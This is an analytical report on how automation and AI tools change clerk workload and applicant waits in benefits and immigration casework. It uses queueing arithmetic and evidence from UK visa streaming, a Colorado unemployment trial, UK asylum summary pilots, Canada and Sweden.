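Applicants can wait even if the clerks have enough time on average, because applications arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. The simplest model has one clerk, random arrivals and handling times that vary randomly around an average. The average wait before the clerk starts on a case is then

wait = *u* / (1 − *u*) × average handling time

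where *u* is the share of the clerk's time that the work fills. At 95%, the wait is 0.95/0.05 = 19 handling times. At 85%, it is 0.85/0.15 = 5.7. Cutting the work by about a tenth therefore cuts the wait by 70%. With 22-minute cases, the wait falls from seven hours to two.

The case-mix effect offsets part of this gain. If a clerk with a proportional share of the invented caseload is 95% busy, automating her simple cases lowers *u* to 69% and the wait to 2.2 handling times. But the average handling time rises from 22 to 40 minutes, so the wait is about an hour and a half. It would have been 49 minutes if the average had not changed.

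Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version, which multiplies the wait by a factor for how much handling times vary. In their example, a manual task takes about an hour, with little variation. The AI route needs a 30-minute review, but 15% of tasks come back for long corrections, so the average is 51 minutes, with much more variation. If manual work would fill half the team's time, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without. The AI route shortens the wait only when manual work would fill more than 76% of the team's time. At 90%, it cuts the wait from about five hours to three.

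Their model also predicts that reviewers will check less as the queue grows, because every extra minute on one case delays everyone behind it. Reviewers who weigh their time sensibly would do this even without being lazy or biased. The reduced checking would lower *t_r* at the busiest times and raise *k* afterwards.

Handling time doesn't explain waits of several months, since even 19 handling times of 22 minutes add up to less than a working day. Long waits can come from waiting for documents. Paul Shute, a former official at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, told The War Horse, a military news site, that about 86% of the time a disability claim was pending went on gathering and making sense of evidence. Adding clerks does little to shorten that wait if the missing item is a hospital record. Long waits can also come from a backlog.

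### When arrivals exceed capacity

As *u* approaches 100%, the wait in the formula grows without limit. Above 100%, the wait never stabilizes, because more work arrives each week than the clerks can do. If the invented office has only 2 million minutes of clerk time a year, it falls 200,000 minutes short and leaves about 9,100 cases of average length undone.

Automation stops the growth only if it saves more time than the shortfall. Moving a simple case to sign-off saves 5.5 minutes, so the office would have to move about 36,400 of its 60,000 simple cases. Fully automating a case saves 10 minutes, so 20,000 cases would be enough, before accounting for any sampling or returns. Bartolucci and Vivo derive the general formula for this minimum number of cases, which is the shortfall divided by the minutes saved per case.

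If the office has staff for only 1.5 million minutes of work a year, it can't keep up even by automating every simple case, because the hard cases alone need 1.6 million. The backlog grows by 2,500 hard cases a year. By Little's law, a standard result that *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies to review queues, the expected wait is the backlog divided by the number of cases closed in a period. The clerks close 37,500 hard cases a year, so the wait grows by about 24 days each year. The office could truthfully report that most applicants get an immediate decision, even though people with hard cases wait longer every year.

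US Citizenship and Immigration Services was in this position in fiscal 2021, when it completed 78.6% as many applications as it received, according to the American Action Forum's *The Budgetary and Economic Tradeoffs of Reducing the Immigration Backlog*. State unemployment offices faced a more extreme version of the problem during the pandemic. Ho and colleagues report that one state's staff grew by only 42% from 2020 to 2021, and that for much of 2020 over a third of applicants across the country waited more than a month for benefits. At the height of the surge, claims reached 33 times their normal number. Software that decided 90% of them would still have left clerks with more than three times as many claims as before, and probably the harder ones.

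A team that can handle the average review load may still fall behind in a busy month. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulated a routing policy on several sets of fraud data. On one of them, an average of 46% of events needed review, but the share exceeded 50% in 41% of the simulated periods. A team able to review 50% of events would regularly fall behind and need the quieter periods to catch up.

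An agency can also use the saved hours to reduce its staff, which leaves *u* unchanged. The US Department of Veterans Affairs took 5.6 days to complete an education claim in January 2026, about the same as in previous years, but with fewer staff and more automation, according to GovCIO Media's *Digital GI Bill Automation Speeds VA Benefits Delivery*.

### What the formula leaves out

Clerks do more than casework, so cutting casework time by a given percentage cuts their total hours by a smaller one. In Norway, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* calculated the effect of using AI to replace one of the two radiologists who read each screening mammogram. This would halve the screen-reading work but have only a low to moderate effect on the radiologists' overall workload, because they also examine patients with symptoms. Similarly, if a clerk spends half her week on applications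 and half on phone calls, a 27% cut in application time would save her 13.5% of her week.

The example also assumes that a hard case takes 40 minutes, whether a clerk does it between two easy cases or after five other hard ones. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plant operators, Bainbridge (1983) argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise a similar concern about radiologists, who could get more tired and make more mistakes if software removed the normal images. They suggest more frequent breaks and mixed lists. Neither paper measures the risk, so for clerks it is a plausible conjecture. If hard cases took 44 minutes instead of 40, the saving from automating every simple case would fall from 27% to 20%, and at 55 minutes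 there would be no saving.

New clerks may also learn more slowly without easy cases. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback, and that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Nash and colleagues propose giving trainee radiologists selected normal images, or having them give a second report on images that software has cleared. A benefits office could similarly reserve 5,000 simple cases a year for trainees, which would take at least 50,000 minutes and reduce the saving by at least 2.3 percentage points. The idea that clerks trained only on hard cases do worse is also a conjecture, since neither work tested it on trainees or clerks.

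Finally, *N* may not stay at 100,000. If an application takes ten minutes on a phone and the answer comes the same day, more people may apply, including some who always qualified but were put off by the paperwork. Canale advises measuring changes in demand separately from changes in the work per case. This effect does not seem to have been measured in automated casework, so it too is a conjecture. Extra simple cases would add little work for the invented office, at about two minutes each for sampling and returns. Extra hard cases would take 40 minutes each, and 11,700 of them, a rise of 29%, would cancel the 21% saving. It would be hard to tell what caused such a rise. For example, calls to HMRC increased from 35 million to 38 million in a year even as the agency steered people online, but frozen tax thresholds were also bringing more people into the tax system.

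## UK visit visas: clerk time in a sorted caseload

The UK Home Office uses software to sort visit visa applications into groups, but clerks decide every application, so the automation share is zero. Each group has a daily target for the number of decisions a clerk should make, which gives a rough idea of how long each decision takes. These targets appear in inspection reports by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The inspectors did not time the clerks.

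### Croydon and Istanbul in 2017

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) covers two of the 16 offices that then decided visa applications. Both used a streaming tool that rated each application green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk, based on a series of yes/no questions and data on past immigration abuses. Istanbul also had a super green group, mainly for people who had visited the UK before and were applying in similar circumstances.

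The minutes in the table assume a 7.4-hour shift spent entirely on decisions.

| Rating | Croydon target per day | Minutes per decision | Istanbul target per day | Minutes per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super green | – | – | 100 | 4 |
| Green | 75 | 6 | 70 | 6 |
| Amber | 35 | 13 | 35 | 13 |
| Red | 25 | 18 | 30 | 15 |

Amber and red applications got more time because they needed more checks, such as verifying documents, phoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in the UK. Croydon's clerks had less time than the table suggests, because they did their own photocopying, which the targets didn't allow for. Managers there thought this was why clerks often failed to keep copies of the evidence. Inspectors found 47 Croydon files without any of the documents the guidance required, compared with 14 in a sample of about the same size from Istanbul, where local staff could help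 with copying.

Croydon's figures for January and February 2017 show how the targets translate into clerk time:

| Rating | Applications | Share of applications | Share of clerk time at target speed | Visas granted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 13,560 | 57% | 33% | 96.36% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 15% | 19% | 81.08% |
| Red | 6,421 | 27% | 47% | 48.59% |

If software had granted every green application, the office would have saved at most a third of its clerks' decision time, even though green applications made up 57% of the caseload. Because of the case-mix effect, the remaining applications would have taken an average of 16 minutes each, compared with 10 for the full caseload. With Istanbul's targets and the same applications, the maximum saving would be 38%. Automatic approval would also have given visas to about 494 green applicants whom clerks refused.

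Output often differed from the targets. Given Croydon's case mix in early 2017, a clerk who met every target would decide about 44 visit applications a day. Croydon's monthly averages from June to October 2016 ranged from 34 to 76, and Istanbul's from 72 to 117. In October and November, Istanbul's average rose to 137 a day, or just over three minutes per decision. That daily rate exceeds even the super green target, so an easy mix of cases can't fully explain it. Managers said they had borrowed some decision-makers and some staff may have worked slightly longer days. Borrowed clerks would inflate the average if the office counted their decisions but not their days. Bolt doesn't say whether it did.

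Croydon staff repeatedly told inspectors that the office cared more about quantity than quality. In December 2017, responding to a Guardian story, the Home Office (2017) said there was no evidence that its operational standards affected the quality of decisions. It pointed to a training test for new clerks and daily checks by managers, but neither measures whether clerks decide worse when they have less time.

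### Accurate sorting or deference

The share of visas granted falls from green to red. This could be because the tool sorted applications accurately or because the colour influenced the clerks. The rates can't show which happened, because nobody knows how many of the roughly 3,300 red applications that clerks refused would have been refused without the label.

The extra checks are a third possible explanation. A clerk who spends 18 minutes on a file and phones the employer will find more problems than one who spends six minutes reading. Red applications could therefore be refused more often even if they were no worse than green ones and clerks ignored the colour.

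Ratings and decisions did not always match. Croydon granted 72% of settlement applications (from people who wanted to live in the UK) that the tool rated red, but only 62.5% of those it rated amber. Accurate sorting or deference to the ratings would have produced a higher grant rate for amber than for red. Bolt doesn't give the number of applications, so the difference may be due to chance.

To separate these explanations, an office would have to show clerks the same kind of application under different colours, or under none. Something close to this happened by accident in Croydon, when someone temporarily deleted one of the tool's questions and some applications that would normally have been green became amber. If clerks had refused more of them than usual, the cause would have been the amber label or the extra checks that came with it, since the applicants were the same kind of people.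 Bolt mentions only the extra work, about seven minutes per application at target speed.

### When a clerk disagreed with the rating

A manager had to approve any decision that contradicted the rating, such as refusing a green application or granting a red one, before it went out. A decision that matched the rating needed approval only if the applicant had an adverse immigration record or the clerk suspected deception.

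Clerks with a daily target therefore had a reason to agree with the tool. A clerk who wanted to grant a red application had to explain why to a manager, but she could refuse it without asking anyone. Refusing also took time, because she had to write reasons for the applicant, so the incentives for red applications were mixed. For green applications, both the approval rule and the paperwork favoured a grant.

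Disagreements also took up managers' time. Croydon's clerks made over 3,600 decisions against the rating in the two months, and 86% of these were grants to red applicants. The office had five managers instead of the agreed eight, so each had about 18 of these decisions to check per working day. The managers told inspectors they had been unable to do any random checks of other decisions. Green grants, which made up 55% of all visit visa decisions, could therefore go out without anyone reviewing them.

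Green grants would also have been hard to check later, because guidance told clerks not to keep supporting documents for these cases and to justify the decision in a note instead. Of 40 Croydon grants that inspectors sampled, 25 had incomplete or generic notes, and 13 of those used nearly the same pasted paragraph, which cited the green rating. In an amber case, the pasted note said the clerk had completed a set of extra checks, but the Home Office later admitted that nobody had carried them out.

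Bolt warned that the rating could become "a de facto decision-making tool" because of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports the rating and overlook evidence against it. He did not measure this effect. Staff told inspectors that the rating was usually right but only a guide. However, when inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to use the rating to justify them.

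The Home Office rejected Bolt's recommendation on confirmation bias. It said that clerks had to assess every application against the Immigration Rules whatever its colour, so the rating did not determine decisions. It also said that a review regime introduced in April 2017, after the inspection, included a daily random check that would cover green grants. The random check addressed the gap in the reviews, but the requirement to assess every application doesn't show how much the colour affects clerks' assessments.

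### The 2020 suspension and the replacement

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a legal challenge against the streaming tool (Neal, 2023, *An inspection of visit visa operations*). They argued that the tool, which used nationality data, discriminated unlawfully by race and contained feedback loops. Such a loop can arise if a red rating leads to closer checks, which find more grounds for refusal, and those refusals then enter the data as evidence that the rating was right. The Home Office suspended the tool on 6 August 2020 as part of its response to the case.

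Staff then sorted applications by hand, using four criteria:

- recent travel to the UK or Ireland, or residence in certain European countries
- a trip that costs no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment, by the applicant or a sponsor
- a stay of less than a month

An application that met at least three criteria was "non-complex" and went to a junior clerk. The rest were "complex" and went to a more senior one.

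In November 2021 the Home Office partly automated this step with the Complexity Application Routing Solution (CARS). CARS also sends an application to the complex group if it matches a risk profile. Nationality still matters, because a minister can authorise closer examination of people from listed countries. At the end of 2022 there were 41 such profiles, covering 21 nationalities. One covered everyone of a particular nationality who applied for a six-month visa at a certain centre, because about 6% of such applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Neal's inspectors thought this profile was too broad and couldn't see how it would reduce the risk, since clerks couldn't tell from it what to check.

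CARS takes up staff time before a clerk sees the application. Employees called uploaders type in details such as income and employment, link the documents and look for earlier applications. Their targets were 70 applications a day in Croydon and 50 in Liverpool, or about six and nine minutes per application. One uploader told inspectors that they were "just looking for trigger words". Clerks complained that data-entry mistakes were causing a growing number of routing errors, and some corrected the errors themselves because that was quicker than reporting them.

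### Re-routed applications

Junior clerks had a target of 40 to 50 non-complex decisions a day, or 9 to 11 minutes each. Senior clerks had a target of 25 complex decisions, or 18 minutes each, the same as for red applications in 2017. Inspectors checked 100 applications from around the world and found that the tool had routed 99 correctly, although a clerk should then have re-routed three of those. The other one had gone to the non-complex group without meeting the criteria.

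This sample tested only whether the tool followed its rules. The re-routing figures are more useful for judging whether those rules identify the applications that need a senior clerk. Junior clerks either granted a visa or passed the application to a senior colleague. Of the 3,620 applications received on 1 November 2022 that started as non-complex, they passed on 529, about 15%.

| Group | Applications | Decided within 15 working days | Took longer | Still undecided at the end of 2022 |
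| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stayed non-complex | 3,091 | 92% | 7% | 1% |
| Complex from the start | 2,660 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| Re-routed to complex | 529 | 30% | 66% | 4% |

These are elapsed times, and most of that time was waiting. In January 2023, Liverpool was deciding non-complex applications on day 6 and complex ones on day 15, while Croydon was deciding them on days 4 and 9. A re-routed application waited for a junior clerk and then for a senior one. Liverpool staff received updated work lists only twice a day, so a senior clerk couldn't get a re-routed application until the next morning. Re-routed applications may also have been harder than the average complex one, which would have made them slower even without the extra step.

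Re-routing also adds clerk time. If the junior clerk spends 10 minutes on an application before passing it on, and the senior clerk takes 18, the total is 28 minutes, 10 more than if the tool had sent it to the senior clerk directly. Neal called this double handling, and the Home Office replied that it was a sensible safeguard. Both descriptions can be true, since the 15% rate doesn't show how many of the re-routed applications needed a senior clerk. Liverpool's junior clerks never learned what happened to the applications they passed on. Some re-routed applications to avoid asking permission to do extra checks, and others did so because an application matched several risk indicators they remembered. In Croydon, a senior caseworker checked that an application was complex before it was passed on.

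Applications that a junior clerk re-routed did not count towards her target. To get credit for 45 decisions while re-routing 15% of her applications, she had to get through about 53, which cut the time for each from 10 minutes to a little over 8. If she spotted a problem at once, she could re-route the application and lose little time. If she found it after eight minutes, re-routing would earn her no credit for that time, but granting the visa would still count. Managers said they adjusted targets for personal circumstances and put quality first, but clerks said their monthly meetings focused on quantity. Neal doesn't report how often the target changed a decision.

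### The inspectors' search for confirmation bias

Neal's inspectors also looked for signs that the routing had influenced decisions and found none in 81 of the 100 sampled applications. In the other 19, the clerk had written that she had taken the routing result into account. Staff said this was a standard sentence, and the Home Office said clerks had to record the result to show that someone of the right grade had made the decision. The inspectors thought the sentence conflicted with the guidance on confirmation bias.

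The 81 clean files are weak evidence of independent judgment, because a clerk who defers to the routing result has no reason to write that down and may not know she is doing it. Senior clerks told inspectors that they didn't look at the routing result, but they receive only complex applications, so they know the result without looking.

One manager said that CARS influenced decisions less than its predecessor had: "Under the old system, red was refuse and green was issue." That description of the old system contradicts the Home Office's position in 2017. It fits Croydon's green applications but not its red ones, because clerks granted almost half of the red ones.

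The replacement system also changed which decisions managers reviewed. The policy was to check 10% of non-complex and 10% of complex decisions every day, whether or not the clerk had agreed with the software, so clerks could no longer avoid a review by agreeing. This policy would have meant about 2,400 reviews in Croydon's two months in 2017, fewer than the 3,600 decisions against the rating, but about 1,300 of the reviews would have been of green grants.

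Neal was concerned that offices weren't fully following the policy, and found that they did fewer reviews when they had many new clerks, whose work presumably needed the most checking. A manager or colleague had reviewed 16 of the 100 sampled applications, and inspectors doubted the quality of two of those reviews. The 16 may include applications that always needed a manager's approval, such as those from unaccompanied children, so they don't show that offices met the 10% target. The Home Office (2023) accepted all five of Neal's recommendations, made CARS permanent and revised its review rules in March 2023.

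### Fewer complex applications by 2025

Neal's inspectors heard that managers wanted to be bolder with the tool and expected more applications to become non-complex. The non-complex share does seem to have grown. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that the Home Office received 4.23 million visit visa applications between January 2024 and June 2025, and that CARS routed 21.2% of them as complex, compared with 42% on the single day in 2022. Meanwhile, the number of risk profiles for visit visas grew to over 200, and clerks still decided every application.

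The Home Office also changed the targets. It divided countries into three groups, with targets ranging from 35 to 80 non-complex decisions a day and from 22 to 35 complex ones. That allowed 6 to 13 minutes for a non-complex decision and 13 to 20 for a complex one. In the group with the highest targets, junior clerks had about the same target as Croydon's clerks had for green applications in 2017. Clerks told inspectors that they could manage the target for one group of countries but struggled with the other two.

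Non-complex applications now take 62% to 70% of clerk time at target speed, assuming that the countries with the highest targets for one kind of application also have the highest for the other, and likewise for the lowest. The same calculation for 1 November 2022, with applications grouped by the tool's initial routing, gives 40% to 46%. Approving all non-complex applications automatically could therefore save much more clerk time than before, but it would also be riskier, because many of them would probably once have gone to a senior clerk.

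Managers now review a smaller share of experienced clerks' decisions than the 2022 policy required. On one day a month, they check at least 25% of a clerk's non-complex decisions or at least 50% of her complex ones. With 20 working days in a month, that is about 1.25% and 2.5% of all her decisions, compared with 10% under the earlier policy. Managers also review every decision by a clerk in training and every application in the fastest paid service, and a separate team samples decisions where it has noticed a problem.

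Tuckett's report recommends that the Home Office make sure its daily targets aren't reducing the quality of decisions. The inspectors, who worked under his predecessor, Bolt, heard of no attempt to find out whether the targets led to more overstaying or other immigration abuse. The Home Office would struggle to measure the effect on overstaying because it has no reliable figures on how many visitors overstay.

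## Measured clerk time with and without automation

Daily targets like those for UK visit visas show how fast managers want clerks to work. Measuring how much time automation saves requires timing clerks on comparable cases with and without it.

### An ideal test

The best test would randomly assign applications from a single pool to either review or full manual processing. Without random assignment, simple cases tend to go to the software and hard ones to clerks, so the comparison mostly measures differences in difficulty. The testers would time the whole case, including phone calls, re-routing and later corrections. Assessors who didn't know how a case had been processed would then judge whether the decision was right, because clerks can also save time by no longer reading the files.

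Timing a single step can overstate how much time a tool saves. Anna's clerk spent 10 of 55 minutes reading the file, so a tool that halves the reading time saves 9% of the total handling time. If the clerk then spends five minutes checking the tool's summary, the tool saves no time.

The test would also need a lot of cases. Suppose handling time averages 55 minutes with a standard deviation of 40. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving at the usual 5% significance level, an agency needs about 830 cases in each group. To detect a rise in wrong decisions from 5% to 7%, it needs about 2,200 in each group. A small trial is therefore more likely to detect a time saving than an accompanying rise in errors.

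Live claims also pose a problem because an agency decides each one only once, so only one clerk can process it. Researchers can give old claims to several clerks, but those clerks can't phone an employer about a dismissal from two years ago. A trial in Colorado comes closest to the ideal, although it timed only one step.

### Colorado: writing questions for claimants and employers

In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI tool with Colorado's unemployment insurance agency. When a claimant and an employer give different accounts, a clerk writes follow-up questions to one or both. The researchers watched clerks at work and found this step tedious and slow. Many clerks kept their own spreadsheets of stock questions, which they copied into the case system and adapted to the claim.

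The tool's first model read the claim and suggested topics, such as an accusation that the claimant fell asleep on a night shift. The clerk chose among them or typed her own instructions, and a second model drafted the questions. She could then edit, delete or add questions before submitting the list.

Eight clerks worked on a sample of 200 old claims in which the employee had quit. Each clerk handled ten claims a week and switched every week between working with and without the tool. The researchers randomly chose which came first. Each claim went to four clerks, two with the tool and two without. Because the same clerks and claims appear on both sides of the comparison, case mix can't explain a difference between them. The clerks completed 788 of the planned 800 questionnaires because one clerk was promoted and didn't finish. The software recorded how long each draft took.

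With the tool, the average drafting time fell by 4 seconds. The p-value was 0.8, which means that a tool with no effect on drafting time would produce a difference at least this large about 80% of the time. With only eight clerks, the margin of error is wide, and the results are consistent with the tool saving half a minute per questionnaire or adding half a minute.

The average combines two opposite effects. On easy claims, which took only a few minutes, the tool helped clerks confirm that there was little to ask, so they moved on sooner. On complex claims, they used the time they had gained to edit the draft so that it covered the details that mattered. Clerks submitted the model's draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it 1% of the time. The questionnaires grew from an average of 3.8 questions to 4.3. The trial didn't measure how long it took people to answer the extra questions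 or clerks to read the answers.

A staff survey alone would have made a good case for buying the tool, because all eight clerks called it useful and six said they would use it regularly. Only half thought it saved time.

### Why a before-and-after comparison would have misled

Six quality reviewers and senior managers from the agency compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them. They had no clear preference between drafts written by clerks with the tool and those clerks wrote without it.

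The reviewers also compared trial drafts with the questionnaires that the agency had originally sent:

| Draft compared with the original questionnaire | Reviewers preferred the draft | Reviewers preferred the original | Comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's draft, unedited | 54% | 31% | 90 |
| Trial clerk's draft, without the tool | 56% | 26% | 105 |

Clerks in the trial who worked without any software improved on the old questionnaires by at least as much as the model did. An agency that looked only at the model's result would have missed this and concluded that the software writes better questions than its clerks. Magesh and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the clerks' result. The participants may have been more experienced than the average clerk. They had no backlog and saw all the relevant information on one screen. They may also have taken more care because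 they knew they were in a study (the Hawthorne effect).

Comparisons of clerk time have the same problem. If an agency picks its better clerks for a pilot, gives them a tidier screen and compares their speed with last year's average, it will credit the software with any time saved by the choice of clerks and the new screen.

Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts that clerks had edited to the model's own, so an agency that told clerks to edit less would save time but send out worse questions. The tool may also have helped weaker clerks. Two participants said it often showed them topics they would have missed. Reviewers rated the work these two did without the tool below their colleagues'. With it, they asked roughly one more question per claim, and reviewers clearly preferred those drafts. Such software could plausibly help an agency that has just hired many new clerks, but this evidence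 comes from only two people.

The trial measured drafting, which is a small part of handling a disputed claim. Fact-finding can take weeks, mostly because the clerk is waiting for replies. If better questions avoid a second round of questions, the tool could save far more time than its effect on drafting suggests. The researchers couldn't observe whether this happens, because the claims were old and nobody sent the questions.

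The model was also weak by current standards. Claims data had to stay inside the agency's secure system, so the researchers used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, and trained it on 46,000 examples. A current model might need less editing on complex claims, but the 4-second result can't show how much time that would save.

### UK asylum: 23 minutes and 37 minutes

The Home Office reported much larger savings from its 2024 pilots of the asylum tools that summarise interviews and search policy. The pilots involved more clerks than the Colorado trial but had a weaker design.

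| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | May–June and September–October 2024 | October–December 2024 |
| Clerks with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Clerks without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Step timed | Reviewing the transcript | Finding country policy |
| Average saving per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

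The Home Office reports that summaries saved clerks 23 minutes per transcript, or 32%. If the 32% is a share of the normal review time, clerks took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the clerk wrote the decision, but the Home Office gives no percentage for these savings.

The pilots ran in different offices and nobody tested the tools together, so using both may not save the full hour per case that the two figures add up to. The Home Office also doesn't report the handling time of a whole case, so an hour could be a large or a small share of the work.

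Clerks logged their own times, which the Home Office warns can be inaccurate because of faulty recall. Clerks who know they are testing a time-saving tool may also expect to be faster. The Home Office chose offices that were available to take part and doesn't describe any random assignment of clerks or cases. In the search pilot, the two groups had similar mixes of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so case mix is less likely to explain the difference in times. The published note doesn't report a similar check for the summaries.

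The comparison group in the summary pilot was so small that a few slow readers could noticeably raise its average. Suppose 12 of its 15 clerks took an hour per transcript and three took two hours. The average would be 72 minutes, and the extra time taken by those three clerks would account for 12 of the 23 minutes saved. Participants also logged only about three cases each in an eight-week phase. If they worked on more than that, the averages depend on which cases they chose to log.

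### The time spent checking summaries

Technical specialists checked each summary for accuracy before clerks received it. They removed 9% of the summaries because of errors or missing information, and clerks processed those cases in the usual way. The Home Office doesn't say how long the checks took. The 23-minute difference is only in the time decision-makers spent on transcripts, so it apparently excludes the specialists' time.

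The omitted time could exceed the time saved. Of every 100 summaries, 91 reached a clerk and saved 23 minutes each, for a total of 2,093 minutes. If the specialists spent more than 21 minutes on each of the 100, the pilot used more staff time than it saved. Transcripts can exceed 50 pages, and a clerk needed over an hour to review one, so a thorough check might well have taken that long.

In live use, specialists check only a small sample of the summaries. This removes most of the checking work, but clerks now also receive faulty summaries, which were withheld from them during the pilot.

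The Home Office also concluded that the tools didn't affect the quality of decisions, because assessors found similar proportions of sound decisions in samples from both groups. The Home Office doesn't give the sample sizes. Even if assessors had checked all 429 logged cases in the summary pilot, they would have had a good chance of detecting a change only if the error rate had roughly doubled, from 10% to 20%, so the result is evidence against large effects but not smaller ones.

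Critics often cite another figure from the pilot, that 23% of users weren't fully confident in the summaries. This seems to be six of the 26 people who answered a survey, a sample too small to tell us much about whether clerks in general are confident in them.

### Does the summary replace the transcript?

Ministers say that the Home Office's AI tool for summarising asylum interviews saves 23 minutes and that clerks still read every document. But clerks saved those minutes on reviewing the transcript, so *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that clerks read the summary instead of the transcript.

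Both statements could be true if clerks normally read a transcript more than once. The Home Office says the tool is meant to help clerks familiarise themselves with a case again, and participants called the summary a refresher. A clerk who reads the whole transcript once, then uses the summary instead of rereading it, saves time without skipping evidence. But a clerk who skims the transcript because she already has a summary would log the same saving. Only a record of what clerks read could distinguish these cases, and the Home Office doesn't report one.

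The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the tools suspended, argues in *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) that the need to verify AI output often increases workload. The pilot gives this some support. Some clerks said they saved little time because the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each statement came from. (The group attributes this complaint to the search tool, but in the Home Office's evaluation it concerns the summaries.) The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot technically simple and could add them later.

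Extra checking cancels the time saved only if clerks do it. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, report that clerks don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. The rule Norris described to Parliament requires clerks to read all the evidence, which is different from comparing a summary with it line by line. If the critics are right that clerks don't have to verify the output, the saving may be real, but clerks risk relying on statements nobody has checked.

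When an MP asked how the department had validated the tools, Norris cited the pilots' logged cases and said that the Cabinet Office's Evaluation Taskforce had reviewed and agreed the methods. That review gives some assurance about the plan, but it doesn't make the comparison groups larger or the logs more reliable. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, which rules on disputes over access to official information, decided in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information a requester had sought about the pilots' evaluation.

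### Asylum decisions after the rollout

All asylum clerks had the search tool from July 2025 and the summary tool from late April 2026. The 2025 evaluation recommended a full evaluation after deployment. In October 2026, a spokesperson said the department was committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

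*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by the Open Rights Group, compiles some figures from live use that were released through parliamentary questions and information requests. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026, and 45 (22%) failed. A second review covered 56 summaries that had failed or raised doubts, and 30 of those failed, or 15% of the original sample.

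The group compares these rates with the pilot's 9%, but the tests differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. Illingworth explains that in live use, a summary fails if it isn't useful for getting to know the case or scores badly for consistency with the interview. Specialists also score whether it covers the most important facts, but a low score on that doesn't make it fail. The 22% may therefore exclude some summaries that the pilot would have removed as incomplete.

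Failed summaries reduce the time saved. If a clerk saves no time on 22% of summaries and 23 minutes on each of the rest, the average saving falls to 18 minutes. If 15% fail, it is just under 20 minutes. These figures assume that she recognises a bad summary immediately. If she doesn't, she may save the full 23 minutes on a decision that somebody later has to correct.

Agency-wide figures have worsened. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that the group found the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. The average time from interview to decision rose by 29%.

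This doesn't show that the tools slowed clerks down. The number of decisions depends heavily on how many clerks there are and how experienced they are, and the Home Office has had trouble keeping clerks. The Electronic Immigration Network also reports an inspection finding that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, and that those who left had typically stayed about 11 months. If departures continued at that rate, an office could save an hour per case and still decide fewer cases. The time from interview to decision also measures elapsed time rather than the time clerks spend working on a case.

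Decisions per clerk hour would be a better measure. The Home Office could also have introduced the summary tool in some offices a few months before others and compared the two groups, but it gave the tool to all asylum clerks in the same month.

### Canada's 87%

Canada's immigration department says eligibility assessment of simple visitor visa files is 87% faster, but it doesn't explain how it measured this, and the figure can be read in several ways. A 10-minute assessment would now take 1.3 minutes if the time fell by 87%, or 5.3 minutes if the speed rose by 87%.

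The 87% figure may not measure clerk time. When the software approves an applicant's eligibility, no officer assesses it, so officer time on that step should fall by 100%. The 87% might be an average that includes files the software passed on to officers, or it might be elapsed time. Also, if the department compared files that software approved with files that officers assessed, part of the difference would exist without any software, because the approved files were simpler.

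Even if the 87% reduction in clerk time is accurate, the saving over a whole caseload would be much smaller. Suppose half of an office's files are simple and take 12 minutes each, 8 of them for eligibility, while the other half take 30 minutes each. Cutting the eligibility step by 87% saves 7 minutes on each simple file. The average across all files falls from 21 minutes to 17.5, a saving of 17%.

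### Sweden: fewer clerks for more decisions

Unlike the trials, agency records cover the whole case and the whole caseload. But they have no comparison group, so the effect of automation is mixed up with anything else that changed over the same years. The record of US veterans' education claims mentioned earlier suggests a saving, but it also doesn't give the minutes per claim.

The 2020 audit by the Swedish National Audit Office has more detailed records. It examined parental benefit, income tax and learner's permits for drivers, and concluded that only for parental benefit could it attribute lower costs to automation. The full Swedish report, by Riksrevisionen (the office's Swedish name), gives these figures for parental benefit, which the social insurance agency automated in January 2014:

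| Parental benefit | Earlier figure | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automation share | 28% (2014) | 56% |
| Decisions per year | 2.6 million (2014) | 3.3 million |
| Cost per decision | 269 kronor (start of automation) | 197 kronor |
| Applicants with a decision within 30 days | 88% (2013) | 94% (year to August 2019) |

Over roughly the same period, the number of clerks fell by 19% and total administrative costs by 23%.

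These numbers allow a rough check on the case-mix effect from the workload formula. Clerks took part in about 1.87 million decisions in 2014 and 1.45 million in 2019, a fall of 22%. The number of clerks fell by nearly as much, so each one handled almost as many cases as before. If automation had left them with much harder cases, the number of cases per clerk should have dropped. One explanation is that when the software can't finish a case, clerks do only the steps it flags and can then return the case for an automatic decision.

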